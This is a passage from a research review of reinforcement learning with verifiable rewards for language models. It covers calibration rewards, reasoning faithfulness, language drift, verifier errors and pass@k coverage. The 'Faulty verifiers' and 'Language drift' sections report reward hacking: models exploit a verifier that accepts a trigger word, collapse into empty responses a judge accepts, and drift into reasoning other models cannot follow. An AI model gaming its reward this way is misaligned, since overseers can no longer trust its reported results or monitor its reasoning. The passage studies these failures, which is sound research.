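Alternating between the two tasks gave the best average solving scores, 22.7% at 1.5 billion parameters and 40.3% at 7 billion. *S²R* (2025) also used reinforcement learning to train models to check and correct their own answers, and reports that both skills improved. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a solver to revise its answers using feedback from a separate, fixed verifier model. The solver's first-attempt accuracy, before any feedback, rose by about 30% in relative terms, even though ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped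 improving it.

Liu's and Chen's teams both used a program with an answer key to decide whether a judgement was right. If the model's own judgement determines the reward instead, the model can increase its reward by becoming more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) warns that such a model can drift towards approving almost everything, after which the reward no longer helps it improve.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

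Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly and could instead say "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing has an expected reward of 0.1 and abstaining has a reward of 0. The model should therefore guess whenever it has any chance at all. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points and abstaining still earns 0, the expected reward for answering with a chance $p$ of being right is

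$$p-c(1-p)$$

This is positive only when $p$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 3, it should be at least 75% sure. Rewards of +1 and −1 are equivalent to 1 and 0 when the model has to answer, but not when it can abstain for 0 points. If the verifier marks an abstention as wrong, guessing is again best, even with the penalty.

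The ordinary reward also does not depend on the model's stated confidence. A right answer gets a reward of 1 whether the model says it is 55% sure or certain. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, some with the usual reward and others with one that takes stated confidence into account. They trained one set of models on mathematics and another on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model sometimes lacked the information it needed.

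Their measure of calibration error, ideally zero, sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC here measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The new method is called RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards".

| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
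| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other datasets | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

(All models in the table trained on HotpotQA.)

RLVR's apparent improvement in calibration on HotpotQA came only from the model being right more often. Its calibration error of 0.37 equals its error rate of 37%, as it would for a model that always claimed to be certain. The two also match on the other datasets, where the error rate was 46%. With an AUROC of 0.50, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

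The RLVR model did have some of this information. On HotpotQA, the average probability it gave to its answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the RLCR model's stated confidence. On mathematics, the AUROC was only 0.52. A separate classifier trained on the model's mathematics solutions reached 0.78, so right-or-wrong labels can teach a model to detect errors when it is trained on them for that purpose.

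*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise in overconfidence during GRPO training of Qwen3-8B. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. On AIME 2024, the part of the calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

RLCR asks the model for an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $r=1$ for a right answer and $r=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

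$$R=r-(q-r)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of $q=p$, and it then equals $p^2$. For $p=0.6$, stating 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 1 gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also maximises its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

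Not every scoring rule has this second property. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, an honest answer at $p=0.6$ has an expected reward of about −0.07. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which earns 0.

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the Brier term reduced accuracy on the training task by less than one point. Asking the RLVR model to reason about its uncertainty, without changing the reward, lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR's calibration error on unfamiliar data was still 0.21.

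Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. RLCR was 4.3 percentage points less accurate than their own method, DCPO, which matched GRPO. They argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. They reason that if confident solutions are more often right, the updates that make right solutions more likely also raise confidence, even though calibration requires lowering it. DCPO therefore applies separate rewards to the tokens of the solution and the tokens that state the confidence. It also uses the success rate of the group of rollouts as a target, which is less noisy than whether one answer was right. DCPO reduced calibration error from 0.435 in the starting model to 0.128.

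Contrary to their theoretical claim, maximising accuracy does not force the model to put all its probability on one correct solution. On the prime-number prompt, any split of the probability between 23 and 29 earns the full expected reward. Training can still drift to one correct solution, or leave the model stuck on a wrong answer to a prompt.

Later work mostly looks for better ways to train confidence alongside accuracy. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) changes how much weight each sample gets in training and reports gains in both accuracy and calibration on two Qwen2.5-Math models. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reserves two special tokens and uses their relative probability as the model's confidence. Training can then adjust that probability directly, instead of relying on the model to sample a good confidence score.

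### Reasoning that the answer does not need

A model can also earn full reward for reasoning that it doesn't use or that a reader can't follow. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measured both problems on 40 puzzle-like tasks in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).

Their measure of causal importance cuts the reasoning off after each token and makes the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after $k$ of the $T$ reasoning tokens, the score is

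$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A model that gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before it starts reasoning and at every later point scores zero, even if the reasoning looks sensible, because the reasoning did not change the probability of the answer.

The second measure is sufficiency. The researchers removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the original question and once without. If its two guesses agreed, the reasoning counted as sufficient. The test is lenient because reasoning can be clear enough to follow and still be wrong.

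They used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each task. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On a matrix puzzle, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

The likely reason is that many of these tasks did not require written reasoning. Yu and colleagues repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, accuracy was about the same without reasoning. On the others, accuracy was clearly higher with reasoning. RLVR therefore gave the model no incentive to write useful reasoning when a task did not require it, but it did not make the model's reasoning worse on every task.

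A small amount of SFT changed this. For eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers removed, and then applied RLVR. The figures below are approximate values at the end of training.

| Demonstrations before RLVR | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
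| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without demonstrations to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Imitation taught a way of reasoning that the outcome reward had not produced, the reverse of the usual claim about the two methods. But o3-mini is a much stronger model, so the demonstrations may have taught new strategies as well as clearer writing. Adding either measure to the RLVR reward also improved both measures without demonstrations, and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary RLVR.

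Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) tested this in filtered self-training, where a model trained for five rounds on its own GSM8K solutions. One version of the training kept every solution with the right answer, and another kept only those whose reasoning also passed a set of checks. In the first round, about a third of the solutions with right answers failed these checks. The share that passed rose over the rounds when training used the checks, but stayed flat or fell when it used only the answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 45.5% to 51.2% with the checks and to 46.2% without them. Because a right answer can come with flawed reasoning, some studies of pass@k count a problem as solved only if the reasoning is sound.

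### Language drift

An outcome reward also leaves the wording of the reasoning free to change. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages, and some later models have written reasoning that people can't understand. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the model's average KL divergence from human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

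They prove that RLVR sets no upper limit on drift, because the reasoning can change in any way that doesn't lower the expected reward. SFT does set a limit, because a model that drifted too far would have a higher cross-entropy on its demonstrations. These results cover only the drift that each objective permits, not how much is likely. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL tends to stay close to the starting model, which suggests that RLVR may drift little in practice.

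Under a third theorem, limiting drift also limits the reward a model can reach. Drift is measured on the answers as well as the reasoning, so the theorem doesn't prove that readable reasoning must reduce accuracy. Suppose people answer the prime-number question with 27 in 5% of cases. As a model's probability for 27 approaches zero, its measured drift grows without limit, even if its reasoning remains clear. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if people usually get a problem wrong, a model that kept their reasoning but gave correct answers would have changed what the reasoning means. But a model could instead write correct solutions in plain language more often than people do.

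Their experiments provide more direct evidence. They trained three small base models on GSM8K with SFT and with DAPO, using five random seeds each. They then gave three other models part of each solution, without the question, and had them predict the answer it was leading to. For Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, the predictions were less accurate when based on the DAPO models' reasoning than on the SFT models', even when the DAPO and SFT models solved problems with similar accuracy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B there was almost no difference.

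Sullivan and Koller argue that drift occurs when a task requires new behaviour. The base Qwen model could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while the other two could solve very few. With only three models, however, the difference could come from something else about Qwen. The SFT models also had human-written solutions to imitate, in a style the readers probably knew.

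RLVR-trained copies of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following one another's reasoning than SFT-trained copies, so each RLVR run seems to have changed its model's reasoning in a different way. This would make it harder to use one model to monitor another's reasoning.

It is still unclear whether preventing language drift reduces accuracy. DeepSeek reported that accuracy fell when it rewarded consistent language. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a small model with an accuracy-only reward eliminated its language consistency, and adding a reward for consistency restored it without reducing accuracy.

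### Faulty verifiers

Even if only the final answer matters, the verifier may grade it incorrectly. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Programs that compare mathematical answers rarely accept a wrong one but often reject a right one in an unexpected format. Unit tests and language models acting as judges more often accept wrong solutions.

If a verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

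$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

When the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, $J$ is 0.7 instead of 1. If the errors are random, training still pushes the model in the right direction, but more weakly. In one study in the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. The formula predicts no learning when $J$ is zero, so it can't explain the gains from random rewards that Shao and colleagues found in Qwen models.

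Verifier errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more harmful. In a controlled experiment, a verifier wrongly accepted any response that contained a certain word. Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Models also exploit flaws that were not planted. In another study, 5 of 10 training runs with a language model as judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted.

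A test before training can miss such flaws, because the model's answers change as it learns. In a case Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because the strong model's mistakes were more plausible. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) therefore recommends searching, before training starts, for wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and measuring the gap between the reward and correctness under a stricter check.

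## Does reinforcement learning solve new problems or only raise the odds on old ones?

RLVR mostly raises a model's odds of solving problems it could already solve. In several experiments on small models, the trained model also failed to solve some problems in hundreds of attempts, while the base model occasionally succeeded. These losses are small and don't establish that the base model sets a general ceiling on what RLVR can reach, although some researchers draw that conclusion.

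Whether a problem counts as "new" depends on how many attempts the model gets. A language model assigns some tiny probability to nearly every text, so with enough samples it would solve almost any problem. Researchers therefore compare coverage at a practical number of samples, typically 128 to 1,024 per problem.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR-trained models with their base models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures. The RLVR models scored higher with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate questions in mathematics and science,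 the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RLVR-trained version at 128 samples.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and measured coverage along the way.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
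| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 on the test problems and lowered pass@256 only slightly. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

On AIME 2024, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with RLVR solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. The base model solved those 19 and four others. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own more typical solutions. They conclude that the reasoning was already in the base model, though they measured predictability on only two problems.

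*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) makes a similar case with 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding and right after RL. With 64 samples, the base model solved all 29. But it already solved them 23.5% of the time on average, so they were not very hard for it.

Distillation, here meaning SFT on a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and found that it beat its base at every number of samples. Imitation expanded coverage and the outcome reward did not, which reverses the usual ranking of the two methods. However, the distilled model had a far stronger teacher, while the RLVR model had only a verifier. DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with RL, so some of the distilled model's gains may have come indirectly from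 RL.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

One objection is that the base models' scores at high k include lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a sample as correct only if its answer is right and its reasoning is sound. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, applies the usual pass@k formula to this smaller count. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning. If two of ten samples have the right answer but only one of those two has sound reasoning, ordinary pass@5 is 0.78 and CoT-Pass@5 is 0.50.

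They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge each solution several times. On ordinary pass@K the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K the RLVR model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Its advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could solve the problems in a few tries. It had no advantage on Minerva.

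Lucky guesses can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw the same crossings in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the unit tests by guessing. They also read the base model's solutions to its hardest solvable problems and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and 5 of 6 problems from a filtered AIME 2024 set. The automatic judge has a similar weakness to pass@K, since one mistake among many samples is enough to count a problem as solved. If a problem has 20 right answers with flawed reasoning and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of such solutions, it will accept at least one of them 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues report, though, that the RLVR model still scored highly when every repeated check had to agree.

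They also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning under one main assumption, that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Let $s$ be the share of samples with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the chances that sound and flawed reasoning reach the right answer, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups, the average advantages are

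$$A_{\text{sound}}=\frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{flawed}}=-\frac{s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If 30% of samples use sound reasoning, which succeeds 90% of the time, and the rest use flawed reasoning, which succeeds 20% of the time, the advantages are about +1.00 for sound reasoning and −0.43 for flawed reasoning. But the dispute is about problems where the model never samples sound reasoning, so the positive advantage has nothing to act on.

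### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, was trained for much longer and on several kinds of task. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers reported new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss of coverage. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training exploits what already works and may narrow coverage, while prolonged training can explore and expand it.

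Whether RL produces new abilities also depends on the task. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports controlled experiments in which RL raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had left room for improvement on the task and the RL problems were at the edge of the model's ability, neither too easy nor too hard. Mathematics and programming benchmarks often fail the first condition. This may explain why studies on those benchmarks find no new abilities, while some studies on synthetic puzzles do find them.

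### Problems gained and lost

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

times as much. For pass@256, this factor is 256 when $p$ is zero and less than a trillionth when $p$ is one in eight. So once one of eight rollouts is correct, more training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, though it can still narrow the model's range of solutions. They call such training overtraining.

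To count gains and losses, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs and tested it on 976 problems from three other benchmarks. The base model had failed to solve 265 of them in 256 attempts each. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of those 265 at least once. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them, and it failed on 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

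Chance alone moves some problems across this line, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 tries may miss it in the next 256. If nothing had changed, gains and losses would be about equal, so the excess of losses, 152 against 38 gains, is real. The evidence for gains is weaker. Five successes after none would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, but just 3 of the 38 gained problems had five or more successes after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had that many before it. A second set of 256 samples from the base model would have been a useful control.

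Chen and colleagues then gave most of the training weight to problems with few or no correct rollouts, and reduced the weight of rewards relative to penalties. On the larger benchmarks, this mainly prevented losses. Pass@256 matched the base model's on OlympiadBench and rose by 0.2 points on Minerva and 0.4 on MATH-500, where ordinary GRPO had lost 3.2 points. On AIME 2025, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems.

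The largest reported gains come from adding a teacher. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), each of three rounds had these steps:

1. Sample up to 256 solutions per problem to find out which problems the model can barely solve and which it can't.
2. Fine-tune the model on teacher-written solutions to 20 problems near that line.
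3. Apply GRPO to a range of problems chosen for their difficulty.

Across five models, 226 of 538 previously unsolved test problems became solvable. The totals imply that 38 previously solvable problems became unsolved. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR.

This doesn't show what RLVR can do alone, because the demonstrations brought in outside solutions, and Cai and colleagues report no model trained on the demonstrations without RL. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of their base models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt, yet Wen and colleagues considered the same model good enough to judge competition solutions. Its answers were probably cut short or in the wrong format, so some problems may count as newly solved only because training fixed that fault.

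Coverage can also rise slightly without a teacher. Bangera and Gupta measured pass@256 on 128 GSM8K problems for the OLMo model they probed for planted errors. It rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during RLVR, a gain of three problems.

### When a crossing is statistically real

Most of these arguments assume that the crossing of two pass@k curves is real. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tests that assumption.

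The usual estimator computes every point on a curve from the same samples. For example, if one of 128 samples is correct, the estimate is $k/128$, which is 0.500 at $k=64$ and 0.508 at $k=65$. Neighbouring points therefore carry almost the same information, so a long stretch in which one curve lies below another is much weaker evidence than it looks.

Separate error bars at each $k$ cannot establish a crossing either. A crossing is a joint claim that the RLVR model is ahead at one number of samples and behind at a larger one. Each 95% interval has its own 5% chance of missing the true value, so the chance that at least one of them misses is higher. Error bars drawn separately for each model also ignore the fact that both models answered the same problems. Yang's method addresses all of this:

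1. For each problem and each $k$, subtract the base model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's.
2. Average over the problems to get a difference curve, $D(k)$.
3. Simulate chance variation by multiplying each problem's deviation from the average by a random number. Use the same number at every $k$, which preserves the link between neighbouring points.
4. Repeat this 4,000 times, and use the largest swings to draw a band that should contain the whole true curve 95% of the time.

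The method certifies a crossing if the band is entirely above zero at some $k$ and entirely below it at a larger one.

Yang retested four of the model pairs behind Yue and colleagues' result, using 1,000 problems and a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. In all four pairs, the curves visibly crossed, at between 25 and 74 samples. Only one crossing met the criterion. It did so narrowly, and no longer met it after a correction for the number of pairs tested. The other crossings may still be real, because tests of this size often miss small losses. For one comparable pair, Yang estimates that a test on 1,000 problems would detect a real loss only 21% of the time.

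Adding problems makes the loss much easier to detect than adding samples per problem does. For one pair, a test with 4,000 problems and 128 samples each would detect the loss 88% of the time, compared with 49% for a test with 1,000 problems and 512 samples each, which uses the same total number of samples.

### How token limits create or hide a crossing

A response that runs out of tokens before giving an answer counts as wrong. Base models often write longer responses than their RLVR versions, so a tight token limit usually lowers their scores more. Yang tested DeepScaleR and its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits. Differences are in percentage points, and positive numbers favour DeepScaleR.

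| Token limit | Responses cut off, base / DeepScaleR | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at the largest k | Crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 30.6% / 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% / 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | visible at 27, not certified |
| 32,000 | 5.6% / 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | certified, starting between 9 and 33 |

The 8,000-token limit hid the crossing and more than doubled DeepScaleR's apparent lead with one sample. A limit can also make RLVR models look worse. Under an 8,000-token limit, two RLVR models beat their base model on programming problems with one attempt and showed no certified loss at higher $k$. A 2,000-token limit cut off 61% to 82% of their responses, compared with 50% of the base model's, and they fell behind it at every $k$ up to 64.

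### The test on 1,060 problems

For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data, and drew 128 samples per problem with a limit of 32,768 tokens. All four RLVR models started from models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

| RLVR model | Pass@1, base → RLVR | Difference at k = 128 | Certified crossing |
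| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion | 60% → 68% | −2.0 | yes, starting between 11 and 61 |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | 60% → 72% | −2.1 | yes, starting between 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 74% → 80% | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 74% → 78% | −0.1 | no |

Crossings therefore occur in some models, but RLVR does not always cause them. Longer training did not prevent a crossing in ProRL, at least in mathematics, where its base model was already strong. The larger models differed in training recipe as well as size, so size may not explain their different results.

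### Locked onto one wrong answer

With all 128 samples in use, the difference between the two curves is just a count:

$$D(128)=\frac{\text{problems gained}-\text{problems lost}}{1{,}060}$$

DeepScaleR and ProRL each lost 33 problems, or 3.1%. The published figures imply that DeepScaleR gained 12 and ProRL gained 11. The models with visible crossings that Yang examined in this way lost about 2% to 3% of the problems.

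Success rates on the remaining hard problems mostly rose. Among problems that the base model had solved exactly once and the RLVR models could still solve, the median success rate was seven times as high as before. Training could also raise the success rate on one problem and lower it on another that had been equally hard for the base model. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

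This split lowers coverage even if the average success rate stays the same. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, so its pass@256 is 92% on both. If training raises the success rate to 2% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@256 becomes 99% on the first and 0% on the second.

On the lost problems, the RLVR models nearly always finished and gave an answer in the right format. In the test on 1,060 problems, 51% to 58% of their responses gave the same wrong answer, compared with 32% on equally hard problems that they could still solve. In half the cases, that answer was also the base model's most common wrong answer. Yang calls these problems "locked".

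To test how persistent the error was, Yang gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution from the base model on each of nine locked problems. With up to 128 tokens, ProRL never reached the right answer. With 4,096 tokens, often nearly the whole solution, it succeeded in 17% of attempts. On one problem, DeepScaleR or ProRL produced the step needed for the right answer, 179/250, then rejected it and returned to 89/125, the answer it gave in 125 of 128 attempts.

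In Yang's explanation, training sharpens the model's existing preferences, so the result depends on how its wrong answers are distributed. For example, if training on other problems squared each answer's probability on the prime-number prompt and rescaled the total to 1, the near-miss 27 would rise from 40% to 53%, and the two correct answers would fall from 50% to 43% combined. If the 50% on wrong answers were instead spread evenly over ten answers, with no dominant near-miss, the correct answers would rise from the same 50% to 84%.

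Some of the 33 problems may not be locked. The base model had solved 16 of DeepScaleR's problems and 12 of ProRL's exactly once in 128 attempts. If the success rate on a problem stayed at one in 128, there would be a 37% chance that the next 128 attempts would all fail. In a follow-up on 22 problems from an earlier test of ProRL, 13 remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each, so lock-in does occur, but probably at a rate below 3%.

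These results limit the claim that RLVR corrects near-misses. On most hard problems it makes the right answer more likely, but on a small minority a plausible wrong answer displaces the right one. The verifier cannot prevent this on new problems, because it checks answers only during training. Even on training problems, GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every rollout is wrong.

### GRPO and SFT up to 4,096 samples

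Yang also trained both kinds of model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Yang trained four GRPO versions for 100 updates on a pool of 8,000 problems, with different group sizes or a weaker KL penalty, and the SFT version for 132 updates on the 1,405 problems in the pool that had reference solutions. Yang then tested them on 3,000 new problems, drawing 256 samples for each problem and 4,096 fresh samples for the 700 hardest.

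| Training | First k behind the base model | Problems ahead or behind at k = 4,096 | 95% band at k = 4,096, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −10 | −1.0 to +0.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −17 | −1.2 to +0.1 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −16 | −1.2 to +0.1 |
| GRPO, weaker KL penalty | 216 | −14 | −1.1 to +0.2 |
| SFT | never | +24 | +0.2 to +1.4 |

GRPO gained more than SFT with a single attempt: 23 points for groups of 8, compared with 12 for SFT. But all four GRPO versions fell behind the base model near $k=200$, while SFT stayed ahead throughout. SFT's lead is clearer than the GRPO deficits, because only the crossing with groups of 8 met Yang's criterion and every GRPO band includes zero at 4,096 samples.

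Answer variety fits this pattern. In 256 samples, the base model gave 18.2 different answers per problem on average. GRPO reduced this to about four, and SFT to 8.6.

This is direct evidence against the idea that SFT only teaches form while RLVR adds ability, but the evidence is limited. SFT learned from complete solutions, whereas GRPO had only the final answers. The runs were also short compared with DeepScaleR and ProRL, which trained for 17 to 30 times as many steps, and all responses were limited to 3,072 tokens.

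A curve measured to 256 samples also cannot predict results at 4,096. If a model's success rate is one in 1,000 on one problem and one in 100,000 on another, it will usually solve neither in 256 attempts. In 4,096 attempts, it has a 98% chance of solving the first and a 4% chance of solving the second. Yang's predictions from 256 samples had the wrong sign for SFT and for one of the GRPO versions.

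### Small models and current systems

The coverage experiments described here use open models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on school and competition mathematics. The ceilings they measure are not limits on AI in general, because current systems solve much harder problems. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT without human input. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that any method for this problem needs exponential time. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), Lance Fortnow describes how OpenAI's AI also refuted the conjecture that month, with a computer-checked proof.

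It doesn't follow that RLVR made the difference. Neither company has published its full training recipe, and pretraining, demonstrations, other kinds of RL and long searches at test time could all have contributed. Separating them would require testing each model as it stood before RL on the same problem, with the same number of attempts.
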